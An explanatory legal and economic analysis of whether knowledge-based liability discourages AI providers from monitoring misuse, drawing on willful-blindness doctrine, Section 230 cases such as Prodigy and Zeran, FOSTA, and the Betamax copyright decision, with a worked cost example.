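# Do knowledge-based liability rules discourage AI providers from monitoring misuse?

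## How liability can depend on knowledge, and why that might discourage monitoring

Knowledge-based liability rules make a company legally responsible for what its users do only if the company knew about it. AI providers, the companies that run chatbots and sell access to the models behind them, face these rules when a user causes harm or breaks the law with a system (misuse) and the victim sues the provider along with the user. A provider can look for misuse through usage monitoring, the automated or human review of prompts, outputs and accounts.

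Monitoring gives a provider knowledge of misuse. If a provider must pay for the harm it knew about but not for other harm, a company that reads its logs takes on a risk that a competitor can avoid by not reading its own. Critics of knowledge-based rules therefore say that they reward companies for not looking. Lawyers had already made versions of this complaint about video recorders, online forums and internet service providers. It has returned with lawsuits over what OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, knew before two shootings.

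There are also reasons to doubt that these rules discourage monitoring. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and companies have motives unrelated to lawsuits for monitoring their products. The effect depends largely on which state of mind a court requires and how much a provider that never monitored would have to pay.

### Intent, knowledge and fault

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. One form, contributory liability, arises mostly in copyright cases and applies to someone who helps or encourages the wrong. Aiding and abetting is harder to prove, because the plaintiff must show that the defendant took part in the wrong consciously and culpably, so as to help it succeed. Vicarious liability applies to someone who profited from a wrong and had the right and ability to stop it, whether or not they knew about it.

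Apart from vicarious liability, these forms generally require some culpable state of mind, and the standards range from intent down to no fault. Suppose a user spends a month using a chatbot to write messages meant to trick pensioners out of their savings, and one of the pensioners sues the provider. What the pensioner has to prove depends on which standard applies.

| State of mind | What the pensioner must prove | Position of a provider that never looked |
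|---|---|---|
| Intent | The provider acted in order to help the fraud succeed | Safe |
| Specific actual knowledge | Someone at the provider really knew of this fraud | Safe, unless an outsider reported it |
| General knowledge | The provider really knew that some users commit fraud with its chatbot | Exposed, since almost every provider knows that much |
| Constructive knowledge | The provider had reason to know of the fraud | Exposed if complaints or other signs pointed to it |
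| Negligence | The provider left out a precaution that a reasonable provider would have taken | Exposed if a reasonable provider would have looked |
| No fault (strict liability) | The provider's system contributed to the harm | Exposed |

Monitoring increases a provider's liability mainly where courts require specific knowledge of misuse. Anyone who runs a popular chatbot knows that some people misuse it, so a provider has general knowledge even if it never monitors. Monitoring is how it learns that a particular account is running a particular fraud, and under a specific-knowledge rule, that knowledge creates the liability. If general knowledge is enough, monitoring changes little because the provider was already exposed to liability.

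Courts have often required specific knowledge, according to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023), a law-journal article on defamatory and dangerous chatbot output. In defamation suits by public figures, courts have generally required knowledge of the particular false claim, or willful blindness (explained below) to it. In copyright suits, they have required knowledge of specific infringements, and a large risk of infringement somewhere on a site has not been enough. The article also identifies a middle position. A company that knows its software regularly generates one particular false statement, and does nothing about it, may be liable, while awareness of a general problem with false statements may not suffice. This position matters a good deal to a provider that monitors, because monitoring reveals recurring patterns as well as individual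 culprits.

Under the most demanding standard, even specific knowledge is not enough for liability. The Supreme Court applied this standard to contributory copyright liability in *Cox v. Sony* (2026), and the criminal law on helping others commit crimes has long used it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, contrasts two prosecutions. In 2014 the US Department of Justice charged FedEx over drugs it had shipped for illegal online pharmacies. According to the indictment, drug regulators and Congress had repeatedly warned FedEx, which kept shipping even after it learned of arrests and convictions of pharmacy operators. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The other case involved Backpage, a classified-ads website that the government seized in 2018. Its staff had edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers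 on how to get past the site's own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a court convicted three more.

Just Security concludes that knowledge, even combined with indifference or assistance, is generally not enough for secondary criminal liability, and that prosecutors need evidence of purposeful help. The FedEx case is weak support for this, because the Justice Department never explained why it dropped the case and the judge had reportedly doubted that FedEx knew about the illegal drugs. The Backpage case is stronger support, but it complicates the implications for monitoring because prosecutors relied partly on proof of knowledge to prove intent. They also cited Backpage's decision to cap the number of child-exploitation reports it sent to the national clearinghouse. A company's knowledge can therefore still matter under an intent rule, and a policy of limiting reports can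 itself become evidence of bad purpose, at least when there is also evidence of much worse conduct.

Recklessness, which the table leaves out, means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk. This standard can also discourage companies from investigating risks. After a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide on the theory that its executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money. The jury acquitted Ford, but the prosecutors' theory depended on what the executives had learned about the tank. A manufacturer that had studied its tank less would have given prosecutors less evidence to use against it.

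### Why willful blindness does not cover most ignorance

When a company would rather not know, a natural response is for courts to treat its ignorance as knowledge. American courts do this within limits, which the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011).

The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) recounts the facts. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech Appliances, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The SEB fryer had no US patent markings because Pentalpha bought it in Hong Kong. Pentalpha then hired an American patent attorney to check whether its own fryer infringed any patent, but did not tell the attorney about the copying. The attorney did not find SEB's patent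 and wrote a favorable opinion. SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing its customers to infringe, a kind of secondary liability in patent law. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before hearing of a lawsuit against Sunbeam in 1998.

The appeals court found Pentalpha liable anyway, on the ground that it had shown deliberate indifference to a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court agreed with the result by eight votes to one and rejected the reasoning. SCOTUSblog's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A*, a case summary, gives the holding: inducing infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe, and deliberate indifference to a known risk does not amount to knowledge. Willful blindness does, however, and the Court gave it a test with two parts:

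1. The defendant must personally have thought it very likely that the fact was true.
2. The defendant must also have done something on purpose to keep from finding out.

Justice Alito, who wrote for the majority, distinguished willful blindness from recklessness and negligence. A reckless defendant "merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk" of wrongdoing, while a negligent one should have known of such a risk but did not. A willfully blind defendant strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it, so one can almost say the defendant knew. Pentalpha was willfully blind because it had copied a successful product and kept that fact from the person it was paying to look for patents.

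A provider that has never monitored its users arguably meets neither part of the test. The first part requires belief in a fact, so the result depends on how that fact is defined. A provider with millions of users is almost certain that some of them commit fraud, but it believes that fraud is unlikely on any one account. If the relevant fact is what a particular user was doing, the provider never held the required belief. *Global-Tech* does not settle how specific the fact must be. According to the Congressional Research Service, the decision left open a version of this question, namely whether a defendant must know of a particular patent or only of a high probability that some patent exists.

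The second part is the larger obstacle. The Court faulted the appeals court's standard because it did not require active efforts to avoid knowledge. A company that never builds a monitoring system has only failed to act, so it resembles the indifferent defendant whom the Court declined to treat as knowing. A provider would be in a much worse position if it switched off a misuse detector that had begun to flag serious cases, or told its staff not to open victims' complaints. Some design choices fall between these cases and are hard to classify. A provider that keeps no conversation logs has acted deliberately, but it may have done so to protect privacy or save money, and a court would have to decide which purpose mattered.

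Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter, wrote that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that a person can believe infringement is highly probable and still conclude that there is none. Rantanen (2011), commenting the morning the decision came out, thought its endorsement of willful blindness might have profound effects well beyond its own area of law. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and later a co-author of the article on AI speech, praised the decision in a trade journal at the time, calling the rule "truly narrow" and confined to particularly bad facts. The text of the test supports this narrow reading, which is the one that matters for a provider that never looked for misuse.

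### What economists say about choosing not to know

If courts will not treat ordinary ignorance as knowledge, a company may profit from remaining ignorant. Two strands of research help explain when it would, and the first concerns accidents. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied how liability rules affect whether someone who might cause harm finds out how dangerous an activity is. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarize his results and extend his model.

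In the version they use, a potential injurer spends an amount *x* on care, and an accident happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. An accident does either small damage *S* or large damage *D*, and the injurer may or may not know which kind of activity it is engaged in. The total expected cost when the damage is *d* is

C(x, d) = x + p(x)·d.

An informed injurer can choose the care that minimizes this cost for the true *d*. An uninformed one has to choose for the average of *S* and *D*, and so spends too much on an activity that turns out to be safe and too little on a dangerous one. If the activity is safe with probability *s* and dangerous with probability 1 − *s*, and if *u* is the uninformed choice of care, then information saves

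s·[C(u, S) − C(x_S, S)] + (1 − s)·[C(u, D) − C(x_D, D)],

where *x_S* and *x_D* are the best levels of care for the two cases. Both brackets are positive, because *x_S* and *x_D* are by definition the cheapest choices for their own cases. Information is therefore worth having, before one counts the price of getting it.

The liability rule determines who receives this saving. Under strict liability the injurer bears all of *C*, so information saves the injurer as much as it saves society. This is why, in Shavell's analysis, strict liability leads injurers to gather the right amount of information. Under negligence the result depends particularly on whether a court considers only how much care the injurer took or also whether the injurer should have become informed. In a companion article the same year, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can even lead injurers to gather too much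 information, since an injurer who meets the standard of care escapes liability altogether and will spend heavily to be sure of meeting it.

These models fit usage monitoring imperfectly, because the injurer in them learns how dangerous an activity is in general. That is more like testing an AI model before release than reading a suspicious user's conversations. But as in the models, information from monitoring has value only if it arrives before the decision it is supposed to improve. An alert that reaches a provider after a fraud is complete cannot prevent that fraud, though it may still help the police.

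The second strand is about liability rules that depend on knowledge. Assaf Hamdani's 2007 essay *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance* offers an explanation of why some crimes carry strict liability when most require *mens rea*, a guilty mind. The usual explanation is that strict liability spares prosecutors from having to prove what a defendant was thinking. Hamdani's is that strict liability gives people a reason to inform themselves. A rule that punishes only those who know gives no such reason, because people who are genuinely ignorant can go ahead without fear of a penalty.

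Hamdani also argued that ignorance often puts people at a disadvantage, and that where the market makes the disadvantage large enough, they will inform themselves whatever the criminal law says. He therefore predicted that strict liability would be most useful for elements of an offense where people lose almost nothing by being ignorant. One of his examples is the sale of liquor to minors. A shopkeeper has to know the price of the bottle and whether the customer has paid, but can run the shop without learning the customer's age. Strict liability gives the shopkeeper a reason to ask.

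Hamdani's essay implies that a knowledge-based rule's effect on an AI provider depends on what the provider loses by not knowing how people misuse its system. That loss probably varies with the kind of misuse. A user who overloads the servers or pays with stolen cards costs the provider money immediately, which gives it a reason to monitor regardless of liability. But someone who uses the system to draft letters defrauding pensioners brings in revenue like any other paying customer. On Hamdani's reasoning, a knowledge-based rule would discourage monitoring most when the misuse doesn't hurt the provider financially.

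### Human feedback and the state of mind of an AI company

Henderson and colleagues applied this line of thought to generative AI, though they studied the text that models produce and how developers correct it, not how companies monitor users. They considered defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and speech that leads to a death. A chatbot has no state of mind, so in each case a court has to look for one in the company. It may find very little, because nobody at the company decided to say anything about the plaintiff, and hardly anyone there will have known that the model would produce the statement.

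According to the article, developers' own repairs are one thing that could change this. A developer that learns of a harmful kind of output can collect corrections from human reviewers and train the model further on them, which is what the article means by human feedback. This reduces the harm, but it also leaves a record that a plaintiff could use to show that the company knew its model could produce harm of that type. Liability rules therefore "may inadvertently discourage human feedback to correct false speech", according to the article. The article's broader point, made later, is that where liability requires recklessness or something worse, developers might try to avoid it by not inquiring into what their models say or why.

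They also give reasons why liability might not discourage monitoring. Under negligence, investment in prevention may count as reasonable care and so protect the company. If courts used willful blindness more widely, or accepted general knowledge as sufficient, ignorance would protect developers much less, because every developer now knows in general that models produce harmful speech. They call this unresolved. After *Global-Tech*, wider use of willful blindness looks less likely than acceptance of general knowledge, for the reasons Lemley himself gave in 2011.

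The warning is an argument from the structure of the law, and the article gives no example of a developer that cut back on feedback for fear of liability. Some of its own material suggests that the effect was modest at the time. It describes researchers spending "countless hours" on red-teaming, the deliberate probing of models for harmful output, under the same rules that supposedly discouraged it. Large developers also monitor their users. Companies might still look harder under different rules, or look in places they now ignore, so this evidence doesn't refute the argument, but it does weigh against the strong version, in which a rational developer would avoid looking for problems altogether.

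The argument about feedback also applies to monitoring, where it is stronger. A record of corrective training shows that the company knew of a type of harm, but a monitoring alert can show that it knew of a particular user on a particular day. Courts have most often required this more specific kind of knowledge.

The paper proposes dropping the state-of-mind requirement for defamation by AI and judging the system's design by an objective standard. A developer would be liable if it had not used standard practices for reducing false speech. A safe harbor, which shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, would protect developers that had used them. The paper rejects strict liability as a threat to the whole industry.

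### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures helps separate the effects. A provider faces a 1% chance that misuse of its system will cause $500 million of harm, so the expected harm is $5 million. Monitoring costs $1 million, and acting on the alerts costs another $0.1 million. Monitoring catches 60% of cases, and acting prevents the harm in 80% of those. Together, monitoring and acting avoid 48% of the expected harm, or $2.4 million. Of the remaining $2.6 million, $2 million comes from misuse that monitoring misses and $0.6 million from misuse that the provider detects but fails to stop.

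Monitoring is worth it for society here, because spending $1.1 million avoids $2.4 million of harm. But the provider's choice depends on which of these costs it bears.

| Liability rule | Provider's expected cost without monitoring | Provider's expected cost with monitoring | Cheaper for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: it pays for harm it detected but did not prevent | $0 | $1.7m | Not looking |
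| Intent only | $0 | $1.1m | Not looking |
| Reasonable care that includes monitoring | $5m | $1.1m | Looking |
| Strict liability | $5m | $3.7m | Looking |

Under the knowledge rule, a provider that monitors pays $1.1 million for monitoring and $0.6 million for the cases it saw but could not stop. Under the intent rule, it pays only for monitoring. The reasonable-care row rests on the assumption that a provider that monitors has met the standard and owes nothing more, while one that doesn't monitor pays for all the harm. If courts charged the latter only for the harm that monitoring would have prevented, its bill would fall from $5 million to $2.4 million, and monitoring would still cost less. Under strict liability, the provider pays for all the harm that monitoring doesn't prevent.

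Only $0.6 million of the $1.7 million in the first row is a penalty for having looked. The rest is the ordinary cost of monitoring, for which the provider gets nothing back under this rule. Lawmakers could remove the penalty by excusing a provider that took reasonable steps once it had detected misuse. The row would then be $0 without monitoring and $1.1 million with it, the same as under the intent-only rule, so the provider would still save money by not monitoring.

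The knowledge rule and the intent-only rule create different incentives once a provider has monitored. If the provider ignores its alerts, the knowledge rule makes it liable, with or without the excuse, for the full $3 million of expected harm it detected, so spending $0.1 million on a response is clearly worthwhile. Under the intent-only rule, it owes nothing whether or not it responds. A knowledge rule therefore gives providers a good incentive to act on information but a poor incentive to acquire it. Replacing it with an intent rule removes the incentive to act without improving the incentive to monitor.

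A safe harbor on its own has a similar limitation. It removes the $0.6 million penalty for providers that monitor, but those that don't monitor still pay nothing. The protection is worth only as much as the liability a provider would face without it. If lawmakers combined the same safe harbor with strict liability, a provider would face $5 million without monitoring and $1.1 million with it, the same amounts as under a reasonable-care rule. The proposal by Henderson and colleagues takes this second approach, because it offers a safe harbor and also abolishes the state-of-mind defense.

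Willful blindness can also make it costly not to monitor. If courts found a provider without monitoring willfully blind in some share of the cases where harm occurred, and held it liable for the full harm in those cases, its expected cost would be that share of $5 million. This would exceed the $1.7 million cost of monitoring only if the share were above 34%. (With the excuse for reasonable steps, the threshold falls to 22%.) *Global-Tech* gives little reason to expect a rate near that for a provider that merely never set up a monitoring system, though the rate might well be higher for one that dismantled its monitoring after alarming reports.

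Suppose the provider in the example could raise its detection rate from 60% to 90% at no extra cost. Under strict liability, its total bill would fall from $3.7 million to $2.5 million. Under the knowledge rule without the excuse, it would rise from $1.7 million to $2 million, because a better detector finds more cases that the provider then fails to stop. So even a provider that has decided to monitor, perhaps for reasons unconnected with liability, has a reason under this rule not to improve its detector.

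The bottom two rows match the economic theory fairly closely. Under strict liability, monitoring saves the provider $1.3 million, the same amount it saves society. Under reasonable care, it saves the provider $3.9 million, three times the social gain. Kaplow and Shavell described this excess, which could lead to waste. If monitoring cost $3 million, it would cost society more than it saved, and a strictly liable provider would skip it. But if a court insisted on monitoring anyway, a provider under the reasonable-care rule would pay for it to escape the $5 million. If a court instead judged only how the provider responded to what it already knew, the first figure in the reasonable-care row would return to zero, and negligence would discourage monitoring just as a knowledge rule does.

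The table leaves out several other reasons to monitor. A scandal could damage a provider's reputation and drive customers away, and others might refuse to sign up with a provider that cannot describe its safeguards. These are the market costs of ignorance in Hamdani's sense, and if they total more than $1.7 million, the provider will monitor even under the knowledge rule. Regulators can also require monitoring directly, and some of the people who run the company would want to stop a fraud even if no one could sue them over it.

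Insurance is also missing, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that it can weaken the incentive to become informed even under strict liability. A company that investigates its own risk may learn that the risk is large and its costs will be high, while a company that stays uninformed can buy a policy that covers both accidents and the uncertainty about its risk. Insurers partly offset this by raising premiums at yearly renewal for clients with bad records.

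The table counts only the financial cost of monitoring. Users also lose some privacy when a provider reviews their conversations, and some of them lose their accounts because of false alarms. If those harms were included, the best amount of monitoring for society might be well below what a provider facing a $5 million bill would choose.

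## CompuServe, Prodigy and Section 230: when moderating a service created liability

In the 1990s American judges had to decide whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop under defamation law, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. A newspaper is a publisher and is liable for a libel it prints as if it had written it. A bookshop is a distributor and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. Courts treated CompuServe as a distributor, but they treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its forums, which exposed it to greater liability.

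### Two defamation suits

CompuServe sold its subscribers access to thousands of publications and more than 150 discussion forums. One of the publications was Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. The developers of a competing newsletter sued CompuServe after Rumorville called their project a scam and suggested that they had obtained Rumorville's stories through a back door. CompuServe had little to do with the text, according to *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), reprinted in edited form in the online course reader *Software & Internet Law*. An outside firm managed the journalism forum under contract. That firm had its own contract with Rumorville's publisher, who uploaded each issue directly to CompuServe's computers, where subscribers could read it immediately.

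The judge held CompuServe to the same standard as a bookseller. He relied on a 1959 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books whether or not they knew the contents. Under such a rule, a bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would have fewer to read. CompuServe won because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew or had reason to know what Rumorville had published. They also claimed that someone had told CompuServe about possible hacking into Rumorville, but the judge thought this irrelevant because CompuServe would not have learned from such a warning what the newsletter contained.

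This is the constructive-knowledge standard described earlier, and it put CompuServe under no duty to go looking for libels.

Prodigy had at least two million subscribers and advertised itself as a family service, comparing its standards to those of a responsible newspaper. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud in a share offering. Stratton Oakmont sued, and in May 1995 Justice Stuart Ain, a New York trial judge, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher.

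Computer underground Digest (1995), an electronic newsletter, printed the full decision a week later. Ain pointed to Prodigy's content guidelines, to software that scanned every posting for offensive language, and to the "Board Leaders" who enforced the guidelines and could delete messages. Prodigy replied that users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. Ain answered that Prodigy still exercised control, even if that control was incomplete. He agreed that bulletin boards should generally have the same protection as bookshops, but held that Prodigy had lost it through its policies, technology and staffing.

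Prodigy lost because it exercised control over its boards, whether or not anyone there had read the posts about Stratton Oakmont. Its scanning software looked for bad language, so it could miss a politely worded accusation of securities fraud. Liability based on control can be worse for a company than liability based on knowledge of a particular message. A knowledge rule exposes a service that moderates to liability for the problems it finds, and Ain's ruling also exposed it to liability for those it missed.

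In the earlier worked example, monitoring raised the provider's expected cost under a knowledge rule from nothing to $1.7 million. If CompuServe's standard applied to providers that did not monitor and strict liability to those that did, a provider that did not monitor would expect to pay nothing, as long as there were no warning signs, and one that did would expect to pay $3.7 million. Assuming strict liability slightly overstates Prodigy's exposure, because American defamation law generally requires at least negligence even from a publisher. Ain had also decided only two preliminary questions, whether Prodigy was a publisher and whether it was responsible for the Board Leader's work, so Stratton Oakmont still had to prove its case.

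RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), a report from a press-freedom group, says that Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million claim that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request to overturn the ruling against it. Justice Ain declined the request.

The Prodigy judge rejected the objection that his ruling would drive services to give up moderating. He wrote that it wrongly assumed the market would not compensate networks for the extra control and the extra risk. Prodigy had presumably chosen to moderate because some customers wanted a family service. Hamdani later made a similar argument about the market costs of ignorance. This reasoning is fair for Prodigy, but less reassuring for services whose customers do not care what is on the boards they do not use. Congress passed Section 230 less than nine months after the decision, so there was little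 time to find out whether the market would keep services moderating.

### What Congress changed

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act became law in February 1996. Under subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat a provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects providers that voluntarily and in good faith restrict material they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects providers that give others the tools to block such material.

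One aim of Section 230 is to remove "disincentives for the development and utilization of blocking and filtering technologies" that help parents restrict what their children see. Congress referred to the "Good Samaritan" in the heading of subsection (c), and the European Union later adopted a narrower good-Samaritan rule.

Subsections (c)(1) and (c)(2) mainly protect a forum against different plaintiffs. If a forum deletes nine libels and misses a tenth, the person injured by the tenth may sue the forum as its publisher. Subsection (c)(1) bars that claim, however much the forum moderates. Subsection (c)(2) is most useful against the users whose posts were deleted, who may sue over the deletions. So although (c)(2) is the part that mentions moderation, it was mainly (c)(1) that reversed the result in Prodigy's case.

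Congress did not make protection under Section 230(c)(1) conditional on moderating, so a forum that never looks at a post gets the same protection as one that reviews them all. The statute removed the liability risk created by reviewing posts but did not reward services for doing so.

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so disputes over knowledge and monitoring continued in copyright cases long after they had largely ended in defamation cases.

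### Why notice did not create liability

Subsection (c)(1) mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors. One could therefore read it as reversing the Prodigy decision but leaving the CompuServe standard in place, so that a service would be liable once it knew of a libel. Kenneth Zeran's suit against America Online (AOL) tested that reading on facts about as sympathetic as a plaintiff could have.

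In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The post gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number in Seattle and told buyers to ask for "Ken". Zeran had nothing to do with it. He called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but more posts followed, and Zeran kept calling. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. A radio announcer in Oklahoma City then read the first post on air and urged listeners to call the number, and Zeran received many death threats.

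Zeran argued that AOL was liable as a distributor because he had told it about the posts. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this on two grounds, the first of which was textual. In defamation law, everyone who takes part in publication is a publisher of some kind, including distributors, who are held to a more lenient standard. Once a service hears about a post, it must decide whether to keep, edit or remove it, which is what publishers do, and Section 230(c)(1) forbids liability for that.

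The second ground concerned incentives. A service with millions of users would have to investigate each complaint, reach a legal judgment and decide quickly. Since it could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. Anybody who disliked a post could create the basis for a lawsuit just by sending a notice. Under a notice rule, for example, Belfort's firm, Stratton Oakmont, could have pressed Prodigy to delete warnings about it, and Belfort later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

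Wilkinson then argued that efforts to investigate and screen posts would "only lead to notice of potentially defamatory material more frequently", which would strengthen the case against the service. Services would probably respond by giving up on self-regulation. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1997 when interpreting a statute, and critics of knowledge-based rules now apply it to AI providers.

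This was a prediction, however, and the Zeran opinion cites no service that had cut back its screening for fear of what it might learn. The argument also conflates what a service learns from complaints with what it learns from its own screening. AOL would have received Zeran's complaint with or without a screening program. Courts could in principle have held services liable based on specific complaints from outsiders while disregarding what the services found through their own reviews. That would have left the problem of false complaints, but it would not have penalized services for screening. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed a year later, does make some protection from copyright liability depend on how a service responds to notices.

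FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critical commentary, objects that Wilkinson found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision that Congress had designed to encourage screening. The criticism has some force, because the decision protects a service that learns of a problem and does nothing as fully as one that acts. AOL owed Zeran nothing, however long it took to remove the posts. Zeran also complained that AOL kept such poor records of its users that he could not identify the culprit, an issue that the appeal did not reach. Whatever AOL's reasons for keeping few records, immunity does not itself give a company a reason to know more.

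Even so, every federal appeals court that had considered the rule by December 2017 had applied it, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy* (2017).

### FOSTA and the return of a knowledge standard

Congress restored part of this liability in 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The classified-ads site Backpage had used Section 230 to defeat civil suits by trafficking victims. Section 230 gave it no defense against federal prosecutors, who seized the site a few days before the president signed the act.

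FOSTA lets victims sue an online service under the federal trafficking statute if the service's own conduct amounts to the crime of sex trafficking, and it lets states bring comparable prosecutions. One way to commit that crime is to benefit from participating in a trafficking venture, and FOSTA defines participation as "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" trafficking. The act also made it a crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. That crime is aggravated if the defendant recklessly disregards the fact that the conduct contributed to trafficking.

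In a 2022 case against Reddit, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read "knowingly" in the civil exception too narrowly to cover a service that merely learns of trafficking and responds slowly. The plaintiffs alleged that Reddit knew users were posting sexual images of children, did too little to remove them and earned advertising revenue from the traffic. The court held that the plaintiffs also had to show that Reddit itself knowingly participated in trafficking. Under that reading, a moderator's discovery of illegal material does not by itself expose the service to a civil claim.

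Within days of the Senate's vote, however, Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, telling users that it could not put its other services at risk. Reddit banned several communities devoted to paid sexual services the same week. These reactions fit Wilkinson's concern that services facing liability would remove too much.

They are not evidence that services stopped monitoring content. Eric Goldman, a law professor, had warned Congress before the act passed that a service might prefer hardly moderating at all to moderating imperfectly. His prediction is plausible but hard to check, because users can see when a popular section closes, while a company that reviews fewer posts has no reason to announce it.

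### Text that a model writes

Section 230 protects a service against liability for information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A user's post on Prodigy plainly came from someone other than Prodigy. A chatbot's answer is harder to attribute, because the user supplied the prompt, many other people wrote the training text, and the model produced the sentence.

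Section 230 arguably protects AI providers because the software it covers includes tools that pick, choose, analyze, digest, reorganize or translate content. A model that translates a user's letter fits that description, and much other output could be described as digesting what people have written. The argument against protection is that the statute doesn't shield a provider from liability for content it is responsible for creating even "in part". If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real person, no user or website supplied the accusation, and the provider is at least partly responsible for creating it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that AI-written poetry or polemics would go beyond picking and digesting content and so would not be protected.

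Courts often ask whether a company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and the answer probably depends on the output. The invented conviction looks like the provider's own content. A letter defrauding pensioners is harder to classify, because the user supplies the fraudulent purpose but the model writes much of the persuasive wording.

The answer matters a good deal for monitoring. If Section 230 covers the letter, a provider that finds the fraud in its logs and ignores it is roughly in AOL's position, at least against claims that treat it as the letter's publisher. If Section 230 doesn't cover the letter, the ordinary rules on intent, knowledge and negligence apply, and what the provider learned can count against it.

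American courts have given only partial guidance. In 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that TikTok's algorithmic recommendations of other people's videos were TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 did not protect. If choosing a video can be a company's own speech, text composed by its chatbot seems an easier case, though not every court accepts the Third Circuit's premise. In a Florida suit over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company Character.AI sought dismissal in 2025 on free-speech grounds and did not invoke Section 230.

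A German court has addressed generated text more directly. Techdirt's *liability* pages reported in July 2026 that the Regional Court of Munich had temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI-written search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, partly because they drew connections not found in any of the linked sources. The ruling applied German law and does not bind courts interpreting Section 230, but American plaintiffs can make much the same argument about who created the falsehood.

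Section 230 has also become less useful to companies that qualify for it. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial court's denial of that protection. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services would now face long and expensive lawsuits before they could win. An AI provider relying on an untested reading of the statute would run the same risk.

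In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Congress had no timetable for voting on three other AI proposals: Kennedy's kill switch bill, a ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Hawley. In November, senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

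## From the Betamax to YouTube: how copyright law treated services that could not or did not look

Section 230 does not apply to copyright claims, so American courts repeatedly had to decide how much a company must know about its customers' infringement before it is liable. Entrepreneurs read those decisions and designed products around them. Between 1984 and 2012, the courts dealt with the Betamax, a video recorder that sent nothing back to its maker; Napster, a file-sharing service that kept a list of every song on offer; successors to Napster whose operators could see less of what users shared; and YouTube, which received far more video than its staff could watch.

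### A machine that left the shop

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They argued that owners infringed copyright by taping television programs, and that Sony was responsible because it had sold them the machine. The trial judge ruled for Sony. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that Sony must have known of the infringement because copying programs was the machine's main use. In January 1984 the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony. The justices had first voted five to four against Sony, but Justice O'Connor then changed her mind, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a law professor's commentary (Ochoa, 2026).

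Justice Stevens, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), stressed that Sony's only contact with users came at the moment of sale. Defendants in earlier cases had usually had a continuing relationship with the infringer. One defendant owned a chain of 23 stores, let an outside firm run the record counters and took 10% or 12% of the receipts. When the firm sold bootleg records, a court held the chain liable, partly because it had the power to police the counters and liability would encourage it to do so. Sony had no such power over how buyers used their recorders at home.

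The only remaining basis for liability was constructive knowledge, since Sony had reason to know that some buyers would tape unlawfully. Stevens found no precedent in copyright law for liability on that basis. He borrowed a rule from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary article of commerce is not a contributory infringer if the article is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because most owners used it for time-shifting, or recording a program to watch once later. Officials from the professional sports leagues testified that they had no objection to time-shifting, as did Fred Rogers, who made a popular children's program. The Court held that time-shifting was lawful even where the copyright owner objected.

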